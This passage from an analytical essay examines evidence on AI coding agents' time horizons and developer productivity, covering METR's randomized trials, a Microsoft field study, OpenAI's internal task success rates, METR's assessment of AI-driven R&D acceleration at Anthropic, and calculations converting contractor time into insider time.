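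The tasks in METR's trial were much longer, at about two hours on average, which left more time to save. But they may also have been beyond the models' abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, measured in contractors' time. If a contractor would have needed ten hours for a task that took one of these developers two, the logistic formula with a β of 0.8 predicts that the model would succeed 14% of the time. An attempt would then save time on average only if it took the developer less than about 16 minutes. The fivefold ratio is an assumption, and the developers didn't usually hand over a whole task and wait. They used AI for parts of it and corrected it as they went, which should help when the model can do some of the work but not all of it.

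Dividing a task between a developer and AI can also create extra work, though. In Becker's example, AI does the first of two subtasks faster than a person but can't do the second. If the second depends on knowing how the first was done, the developer has to study the AI's work before continuing, and it may be quicker to do both herself. This is a bigger problem for an insider, because she starts with an understanding of the code and has to keep it up to date.

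Higher reliability can also reduce the time developers spend prompting and checking. Becker suggests that AI might need to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers can accept its work without careful checking, though he offers this as an explanation, not a measurement. In the repair example, raising the success rate from 50% to 95% cuts the maintainer's average time from 24 minutes to 15. If she also spent only 4 minutes on prompting and a quick look, the average would fall to 5. Just over half of the total saving would therefore come from checking less closely, which a 50% horizon can't predict.

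Becker and colleagues treat the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in real work than benchmarks suggest. That may be true, and METR's test of unaided agents on two of the same repositories supports it more directly, because it examined what the agents produced. The slowdown alone is weak evidence, since an agent whose time horizon is accurate can still slow an insider down. Separating the two explanations would take a trial in which insiders and newcomers did the same tasks, with and without AI. If only the insiders were slower with AI, the likely reason would be their own speed. If the newcomers were slower too, the agent would probably be worse at the work than its horizon implied.

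The 19% figure is for AI tools from early 2025. METR (2026) believes that developers probably gain more from AI now, but its follow-up trial cannot show how much more because the selection of participants and tasks distorted the data too much.

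## Later trials and field studies of developers

METR started the follow-up trial in August 2025 to test whether newer AI tools still slowed developers down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results six months later.

The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 open-source repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, newer or less mature. The median participant had ten years' experience. As before, METR randomly chose which tasks each developer could use AI on.

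| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, but the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup is harder to attribute to chance. If the two groups were independent samples, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. METR compares the ten returning developers with all 16 original ones, though, so some of the difference could come from which ten returned. The returning developers probably also had months of extra practice with AI tools, in which case better models don't explain the whole improvement.

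### Which way the biases run

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because of which developers joined and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Both kinds of selection make the measured speedup too small, because they remove the people and tasks with the largest expected gains.

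Withholding even a modest share of tasks could make the estimated time savings much too low. Suppose AI shortens the tasks developers submit by 4%, as METR estimated for the new recruits, and developers withhold one task in five because AI would halve its time. The reduction over all their tasks is then about 16%, averaged on a logarithmic scale as in METR's regression.

METR also describes several other problems, which don't all run the same way:

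| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speedup |
|---|---|
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, so fewer developers thought it worth working without AI | Too small |
| Some developers abandoned tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of these tasks | Too small, if the abandoned tasks were the slowest |
| Developers worked on something else while an agent ran | Too small if they counted the agent's running time, too large if they left out time lost in switching |
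| Code quality, tests or documentation differed between tasks with and without AI | Either way, depending on which work was better |
| Developers took on kinds of work that suit AI | Time saved may overstate the value gained |

METR thinks the estimates are probably lower bounds on how much AI speeds these developers up. It notes that the selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI.

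### Differences between tasks and developers

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the public data to see how much AI's effect varied. AI shortened tasks by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because a high cutoff widened the gap, and it gives no confidence intervals. The gap could easily be smaller or due to chance. Tasks with large forecast time savings must also be fairly long, since AI can't save an hour on a half-hour task, so the 12% may reflect task length as much as how well a task suits AI.

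TFD compared developers with a model that estimates a separate effect for each person but pulls these estimates toward the group's average. This stops a few lucky tasks from making someone look exceptional. The largest estimated reduction for any developer was 25%.

TFD then made a rough guess at what the trial would have found without selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, gave the missing tasks an extra gain equal to the difference between 12% and 5%, and treated every missing developer like the one with the 25% estimate. The result was a 20% reduction in task time.

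TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favor large gains and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. It treats every absent developer like the most successful participant, which is certainly generous. The gain could still exceed 20%, because the withheld tasks may have had much larger savings. For example, cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 is a 90% reduction.

### Whether insiders gain less than newcomers

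Other things being equal, AI should help a maintainer less than a newcomer, because the maintainer has less time to save. Some developers in the original trial thought so. One said that in a specialized part of the codebase with a dedicated maintainer, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." Another, who had never written a test for a web interface, got a working one from Cursor on the third request. Becker and colleagues consider this consistent with older experiments by Noy and Zhang and by Cui and colleagues, in which AI's effect varied with experience or familiarity.

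METR's follow-up does not support the simple claim that AI helps less in mature projects whose developers know them well. If that were true, the new recruits should have gained more than the returning developers, because some of the recruits worked on younger projects. But the recruits' estimated gain was 4%, compared with 18% for the returning developers.

This isn't good evidence for the opposite claim, though, because the intervals overlap, and if AI's true effect were the same in both groups, chance would produce a difference this large about a third of the time. All the developers were working on their own existing projects, so the comparison reflects the projects' maturity more than how well the developers knew them. METR doesn't report separate results for mature and less mature projects.

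*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that developers control by typing in a terminal. The group was large enough to compare engineers by how long they had worked at Microsoft. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, counted merged pull requests from January 5 to April 29, 2026.

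Engineers who used the tools in the first week merged 24% more pull requests over the period than a statistical forecast predicted they would have without the tools (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%). The forecast relied on the output of engineers who never used either tool. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025 and found a change of about −1%, close to the zero expected if the forecast was sound.

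To see who gained most, they compared weeks when an engineer used the tools with weeks when the same engineer didn't:

log E[N] = α + τ + (β + γ)d

Here E[N] is the expected number of pull requests an engineer merges in a week, and d is the number of days the engineer used an agent that week. α reflects the engineer's usual output, and τ covers anything that affected the whole company that week, such as a public holiday. β is the effect of each day's use for engineers with 5 to 15 years at Microsoft, and γ is how much that effect differs for engineers with shorter or longer tenure.

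Among Microsoft engineers with 5 to 15 years' tenure, three days of use was associated with 21.5% more merged pull requests. That makes β about 0.065, or roughly 6.7% more pull requests for each day of use. Engineers with shorter tenure gained more than this group, but so did those with longer tenure. If AI helped insiders less, the gain should have shrunk steadily as tenure increased.

The estimate for engineers in their first year was especially large, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat it cautiously. New employees merge more code as they learn the job, and if they also use AI more as they settle in, the estimate may include gains that came from experience. The researchers excluded anyone who first used the tools within six months of joining the company, but that cutoff may be too short.

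Tenure is also a crude measure of context. Someone who has been at Microsoft for 16 years but joined a new team last month may know less about the code they work on than someone with two years there who wrote most of the code they maintain. The number of merged pull requests doesn't measure time saved, because an agent might lead people to take on easier tasks or split their work into smaller changes.

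Another result in the study suggests that such differences in work matter a great deal. By the same week-by-week method, Copilot CLI was associated with a 24.9% gain and Claude Code with an 11.4% gain, although public comparisons in early 2026 generally favored Claude Code for autonomous work. One of the researchers' explanations is that engineers used the two tools for different tasks. If differences in tasks can produce a twofold gap between tools, they could also produce the gaps between tenure groups.

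Weeks with little work may also account for some of the apparent gain, because an engineer on leave uses no agent and merges almost nothing. This would inflate the figures for everyone, and would distort the comparison by tenure if, for example, long-serving staff took more leave.

Engineers with more than 15 years at Microsoft were about as likely to try Copilot CLI, and to keep using it, as those with 5 to 15 years. Their use of the tool is only weak evidence that it helped them, since most developers in METR's original trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed the group down.

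### Why insiders might gain more

Knowing a project also makes it easier to use an agent well. One Microsoft engineer said that experienced developers can break work into pieces small enough for an agent and check the results, but doubted that junior developers could do this as effectively. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites Barke and colleagues' study of 20 programmers, which found that programmers who know what to do use an AI assistant to work faster, while those who are unsure use it to explore their options. Insiders and newcomers could therefore both benefit, for different reasons.

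Developers also lose less time waiting when agents work in the background. A senior Microsoft engineer reported that each round with an agent took 10 to 15 minutes, during which they could review other people's code or attend a meeting.

In the earlier example, a repair took the maintainer 20 minutes without AI and an average of 24 minutes with it, including 14 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. Suppose she now spends 8 of those minutes, when she would have been waiting, on other work, and her clearer instructions raise the agent's success rate from 50% to 80%. Her average falls to 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 10 minutes, half her time without AI.

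The newcomer in that example needed two hours without AI and had 28 minutes of overhead with it. If she also uses the 8 minutes of waiting but the agent still succeeds half the time, her average is 20 + 0.5 × 120 = 80 minutes. She saves a third of her usual time, which is a smaller proportion than the maintainer saves but more minutes. These hypothetical numbers show that an insider's speed alone doesn't determine who gains more.

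Reviews agree that familiarity with a codebase affects how useful AI is to developers, but they don't establish whether it makes AI more or less useful. *One Developer Is All You Need* cites a review of 39 studies that found the effects of AI assistants to depend strongly on the type of task and on the developer's experience and familiarity with the codebase. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also concludes from research on GitHub that familiarity with a project affects how useful AI is, independently of general programming experience.

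General experience may affect how people feel about AI more than how fast they work. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers with at least five years' experience rated programming with AI 0.64 points lower than programming without it, while less experienced programmers rated it only 0.10 points lower. The ratings don't measure speed. The survey ran from June to September 2026, so the five-year cutoff also roughly separates people who learned to program before AI assistants from those who learned with them. The more experienced group may prefer programming without AI because they are used to it.

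### METR's attempts at a better design

In its February announcement, METR suggested several ways around the selection problems. A shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay might persuade more developers to work without AI when asked. METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person used AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer keen users of AI would join. The results would also be less precise, because differences in speed between developers would no longer cancel out.

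Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. People may use AI to build things like data dashboards, which would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much to their projects.

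METR doubts that the gains were this large. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the gap between believed and measured effects in the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The median respondent also estimated a 1.3-fold increase in value for March 2025. METR's original trial was measuring a slowdown at that time, though it studied different people and measured time instead of value.

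METR doesn't appear to have published another trial comparing work with and without AI by the end of November 2026. Its *Notes*, a list of shorter research updates, includes none up to mid-November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines research at one company and isn't a developer trial.

The closest thing to a successor is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that gave every participant the same task and eight hours of active working time. The task was to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

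Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI or choose which tasks to submit, so the pilot avoided the follow-up's two main selection problems. But because no group worked without AI, it measures only how much more one model helps than another, not how much either helps compared with no AI. Testing whether insiders gain less would also require a task that some participants already knew well.

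## Records of real work inside AI companies

Most tasks inside an AI company depend on context. Researchers use private code, build on unpublished experiments, and follow priorities that may change from week to week. In 2026 OpenAI published its agents' success rates on such work, grouped by how long each task would take a person. These success rates are the most direct evidence so far on whether benchmark horizons apply to this kind of work.

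### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that people in OpenAI's research organization, including managers and infrastructure engineers, gave to coding agents during their normal work from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each attempt succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose over the seven months at several task lengths.

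Each length is an estimate of how long a person would take. The post doesn't say who made the estimates, or whether they had an OpenAI researcher or a skilled newcomer in mind. METR's missing-folder fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so OpenAI could have counted a task like that as very short or fairly long, depending on whose time was estimated.

The agents also had human help, which METR's benchmark agents don't get. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

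In November, a second *Research acceleration* (2026) report from OpenAI gave figures up to October for tasks that agents complete on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the January figures can't simply be added to this table.

OpenAI acknowledges that the improvement may also reflect changes in what researchers delegated. The table exaggerates the models' progress if researchers learned which jobs agents handle well, and understates it if they began delegating harder ones. The September post reports that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, which suggests that the table understates the progress.

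Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Some of these rates come from OpenAI's report, and others from the Russian news site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
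| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The second row is surprising if missing context is the agents' main weakness. Researchers' technical questions are often about OpenAI's own systems, which a newcomer wouldn't understand. Yet the September post says colleagues find agents excellent at troubleshooting internal infrastructure. Fewer people now ask for help in one of the main support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. An agent that can search the company's code seems to pick up much of this knowledge. But questions are probably shorter tasks than coding jobs, which would also raise the success rate.

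### From success rates to a time horizon

The logistic formula converts OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. Using the geometric mean of each group's limits as its length gives 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. In October, the log odds of success were 0.46 lower for the longer tasks than for the shorter ones, and the logarithm of the length was 0.69 higher. Dividing the first difference by the second gives a β of 0.66.

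| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% time horizon | 51 min | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the curve became flatter as success on the long tasks improved. Two success rates are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures are especially doubtful because they extrapolate from tasks of at least two hours to tasks of 15 minutes.

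### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses company records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He thinks benchmarks favor neat tasks because a program must be able to score them, while real work is messier.

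His figure of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. It matches the rough calculation above, which doesn't include these allowances, but that may be a coincidence.

The Google figure comes from a chart the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model and covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), fits Naam's general picture. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says people remain involved even though AI is automating some parts.

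Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points in ECI, so an error of that size would double or halve his ratios. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure, compared with 33 times for his extrapolated horizon.

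However, METR's newer results suggest that his extrapolation is about right. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives nearly nine hours. In its November update, METR put the longest tasks for models like GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the benchmark's 80% horizon is between 7 and 10 hours.

The gap is smaller at 50%, but a 40-hour work week is still about 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's rates imply.

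### What else differs besides context

Naam knows that METR's human times are those of newcomers. He assumes this creates a gap of up to tenfold, which he considers too small to explain his ratios. But several other differences between the two measures could each be large, and their effects multiply.

If OpenAI's task lengths are an insider's times, converting them to a contractor's time might remove a factor of five from Naam's 33-fold gap, since METR's contractors took at least five times as long as its maintainers. The standard of success could matter as much, since judging solutions by maintainers' decisions instead of automated tests shortened horizons roughly sixfold in the earlier calculation. Together these factors would account for a 30-fold difference, almost all of the gap, even if agents were exactly as capable as METR's benchmark implies. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whose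 time the estimates assume or how strict the classifier is, so it's unclear whether either factor applies to OpenAI's data.

The mix of tasks alone could also produce a gap of this size. With the β of 0.66 from October, the difference between 79% success at monitoring and 25% at writing code for running models corresponds to a fortyfold difference in horizon if the two kinds of task are equally long, which they probably aren't. Still, a single horizon for "real work at OpenAI" depends heavily on how much of each kind people delegate.

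An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfill. METR writes its benchmark tasks to be solvable with the materials it provides, but a researcher might ask for something impossible or change her mind halfway through. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons and β is 0.8, the 80% horizon becomes almost six times shorter, while the 50% horizon becomes only 1.6 times shorter. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, but its right size is hard to know.

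Errors in the estimated task lengths have a similar effect. Some tasks estimated at ten minutes will take hours, and failures on these reduce the success rate for short tasks. This again lowers the 80% horizon most.

Human help biases the comparison in the other direction. If a success still counts after a researcher has corrected the agent, the records make agents look more independent than they are. The September figures have this problem. But counting every helped task as a failure would underestimate the agents, because some would have recovered without help. Even apparently finished work can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

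Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on which horizon he uses. At 80% success, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. At 50% success, the rough estimate above grew 2.6-fold from March to October. A benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost fourfold in that time, so the gap would have widened by about half. Researchers delegating harder work could explain part of that widening.

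Naam is right that METR's horizons shouldn't be read as the length of job an AI company can give an AI to do unsupervised. The records don't support his stronger claim that real-world capability is dozens of times lower, because they don't show whether the difference comes from weaker performance, a different way of measuring time, stricter judging or harder requests.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

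The best evidence for large gains inside a company comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR examined scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and internal documents, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the public report at length.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

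METR thinks AI research by AI probably accounts for most of this acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If the share were exactly 80%, Anthropic would have improved its models 1.18 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, so that help made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

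METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because a company can spend more on staff or experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. METR also says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

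The earlier baseline is also in doubt, because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR acknowledges that AECI may exaggerate the real improvement, since it measures tasks that are easy to check. A faster rise in benchmark scores therefore can't settle Naam's complaint that such scores overstate performance in real work.

METR's conclusion is still more credible than a company's praise of its own product. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

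But outsiders can't check much of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with OpenAI's monthly figures.

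| Finding | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October | The company's records of its own staff's requests | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks or the judging |
| Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast | Benchmark scores, some from unreleased models | Outsiders can't retest those models, and the tasks are easy to check |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | METR's judgment, using internal data and interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence |
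| Anthropic's staff are about 12 times as productive | Informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program | Staff reported it themselves, with little effort |

The last finding is the least reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure is double what staff had claimed a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to a staff survey in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its reasons were the small sample, the wording of the questions and people's difficulty in judging such effects, which its earlier research had shown.

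### How large gains and short horizons can coexist

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by doing projects alone. An agent's unaided time horizon can't measure that assistance. An agent that usually fails can still save an insider time.

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI has a task that would take her six hours. The agent succeeds 35% of the time, as OpenAI's agents do on tasks of that length. She spends half an hour on instructions and checking. If the agent succeeds, she spends another hour tidying up its work, and if it fails, she does the task herself. Her average time is 0.5 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.75 hours, a saving of 21%. In the earlier example, an agent with a 50% chance of success made a maintainer slower because she could have done the repair herself in only 20 minutes.

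Now suppose she spends another half hour correcting the agent as it works, and this raises its success rate to 70%. Her average falls to 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.5 hours, and she saves 42%. The agent's unaided horizon hasn't changed. Part of what she adds is context, such as which earlier experiment to copy or why a result looks wrong.

Researchers can also run several agents at once. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and by the middle of the month more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four at the same time. Running time isn't the same as useful work, and someone has to check the results. But a failed attempt takes little of a researcher's time if she is busy with something else while the agent runs and can spot the failure quickly.

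OpenAI asked 101 employees in its research organization what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These trades were hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm for the agents than of productivity.

The gains don't require agents to choose the research, either. OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on pre-training, however, said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. McCandlish says METR similarly concluded that AI at Anthropic can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

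A twelvefold speedup on some work can also mean a much smaller speedup for the company. If AI made 40% of the work behind a new model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take 0.6 + 0.4/12 = 63% as long, a speedup of about 1.6. That is close to the effect METR's estimates imply for AI at Anthropic, though the 40% is only an assumption. Doing that 40% instantly would raise the speedup only to 1.67, so further gains would have to come from the work people still do.

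## Converting a contractor's clock into an insider's clock

METR's timings don't establish that insiders always work a fixed number of times faster than contractors. If the ratio were fixed, restating a time horizon in insiders' hours would change only the unit, like converting miles to kilometres. For long tasks, the converted horizon depends heavily on whether the ratio is fixed.

### If insiders are faster by a constant factor

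Suppose an insider does every task k times as fast as a contractor. A task that takes the contractor t hours then takes the insider u = t/k hours. Replacing t with ku in METR's formula gives

p = σ(β(log h − log(ku))) = σ(β(log(h/k) − log u))

This is the original formula with h/k in place of h, so the 50% time horizon is k times shorter in insiders' hours. β stays the same, which means the 80% horizon shrinks by the same factor. METR's November update implies a horizon of about 40 hours for the best models. In insiders' time that is 8 hours if k is 5, 3.3 hours if k is 12, and 2.2 hours if k is 18. (METR's paired timings range from about 5 to 18, and their geometric mean is roughly 12.)

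If contractors take k times as long as insiders, converting to insiders' time divides every agent's horizon by k. The doubling time doesn't change, but agents reach any given task length later. To have a one-month horizon in insiders' time, an agent needs a k-month horizon in contractors' time, which is log₂ k doublings beyond one month. If the horizon doubles every D months, the delay is D × log₂ k months.

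| Insiders' speed (k) | Extra doublings | Delay if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if it doubles every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a contractor's | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 12 times | 3.6 | 13 months | 24 months |
| 18 times | 4.2 | 15 months | 28 months |

Faisal gives Kinniment and colleagues' latest doubling time as 3.6 months, compared with 207 days in METR's 2025 paper. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth per year, the rate *METR Time Horizons* also gives in a post about METR's enlarged suite. At that rate, each tenfold difference between clocks means a delay of one year in reaching a given time horizon. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of AI companies' compute spending. A return to a 207-day doubling time would roughly double the delays.

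Kwa and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that the growth rate matters more than the level. Starting from o1's 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, they calculate that agents would reach a one-month horizon in about 4.8 years. Doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years, while halving every horizon would add only 0.6. By the same method, a k of 12 would add 2.1 years, and k would have to be about 257 to add 4.8. They write that even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would imply that in less than a decade agents will do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

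For some models, the conversion changes the estimated time horizon by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range.

The delays in the table are probably too long for METR's own benchmark, because its self-contained tasks give insiders less of an advantage. Nobody has measured k on those tasks.

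### A fixed cost of learning the project

Learning a project might instead add a fixed amount of time. In METR's four pairs, the contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, an average of about 80 minutes. Kwa and colleagues report only the ratios, so the comparison below is a rough calculation from their four pairs of times. It predicts each contractor's time from the maintainer's, either by adding 80 minutes or by multiplying by the geometric mean of the ratios, 12.4.

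| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Prediction with 80 minutes added | Prediction with a multiple of 12.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 85 min | 62 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 100 min | 248 min |
| Issue 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 85 min | 62 min |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 85 min | 62 min |

A fixed time difference fits at least as well as a constant multiple, and it fits Issue 8 much better. But only Issue 8 can distinguish them, since the other three tasks each took maintainers five minutes, and the contractor stopped work on Issue 8 before the fix was mergeable. The multiple would be right if finishing had taken another two and a quarter hours. That seems long for changes the maintainers scored as minor, but it's possible for someone who doesn't know the code.

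METR's check on SWE-bench Verified also fits a fixed time addition better than a constant multiplier. Contractors took about 29 minutes longer than annotators had estimated on the easiest issues and only 12 minutes longer on the harder ones, so the ratio of actual to estimated time fell from 8.4 to 1.1. However, the check had no measured times from insiders and included only two harder issues.

Which description is right matters little for a five-minute fix but a lot for a task that takes a contractor 16 hours. Insiders would need about 1.3 hours for that task if they are 12 times as fast, and about 14.7 hours if they only save the 80 minutes of learning.

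### Why the cost may grow with the project

A contractor's extra time is unlikely to stay fixed at 80 minutes on large projects. METR's paired issues were small jobs in one repository, and a contractor could fix the missing folder without understanding the rest of the code. A change that takes an insider a month might affect dozens of files, each with its own history and conventions. A contractor would have to learn about all of them, and might discover some of what they need to know only when a reviewer rejects their work.

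But what a contractor learns for one part of a project often helps with the next, so learning time could grow more slowly than the length of the task. The table shows four possibilities, two of which fall between a fixed learning time and a constant multiple of the insider's time. One is the straight line that best fits METR's four pairs, in which a contractor needs 70 minutes plus 2.1 times the maintainer's time. In the other, the learning time is 76 minutes for a five-minute fix and grows with the square root of the insider's time, so a task four times as long takes twice as much learning.

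| How a contractor's time relates to an insider's | Insider's time on a 16-hour contractor task | Contractor's time on a 167-hour insider task | Delay to a one-month insider horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times as long | 1.3 hours | 2,004 hours | 13 months |
| 70 minutes plus 2.1 times as long | 7.0 hours | 357 hours | 4 months |
| Learning time grows with the square root | 5.6 hours | 224 hours | 1.5 months |
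| 80 minutes longer | 14.7 hours | 168 hours | About a day |

The delays are based on an assumed doubling time of 3.6 months, and 167 hours is METR's figure for a month of work. All four rows extrapolate from timings of at most 20 maintainer minutes to tasks hundreds of times as long. The table is mainly useful for showing how far apart reasonable assumptions can be, and the square root is only an illustration.

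If the ratio of contractors' time to insiders' time falls as tasks get longer, converting to insiders' time makes agents' horizons shorter but their growth faster. If contractors take 80 minutes longer than insiders on every task, o3's 110-minute horizon is 30 minutes in insiders' time, while a 40-hour horizon is 38.7 hours. The horizon then doubles 6.3 times between o3 and GPT-6 Astra instead of about 4.5, or once every 2.6 months instead of every 3.7.

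METR's benchmark can't have a fixed overhead as large as 80 minutes, since people finish many of its tasks in much less time, but it does have a smaller one. When METR reviewed recordings of its baseliners, it found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes they spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An employee doing a similar ten-minute job would avoid most of that overhead. For tasks that take seconds, METR removed it by starting the timer after people had read the general instructions. Its scale therefore already mixes times that exclude getting oriented with times that include it.

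Overhead of this kind doesn't explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for agents. Suppose two tasks involve 1 and 10 minutes of real work, and each takes 4 more minutes of reading. Humans then take 5 and 14 minutes, so the second task involves ten times as much work but takes less than three times as long. Agents' success should therefore fall faster than usual as human time rises, but it hardly fell. Overhead that varied a lot between tasks could make success fall more slowly, but nobody has tested whether it did.

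### The disagreement about long tasks

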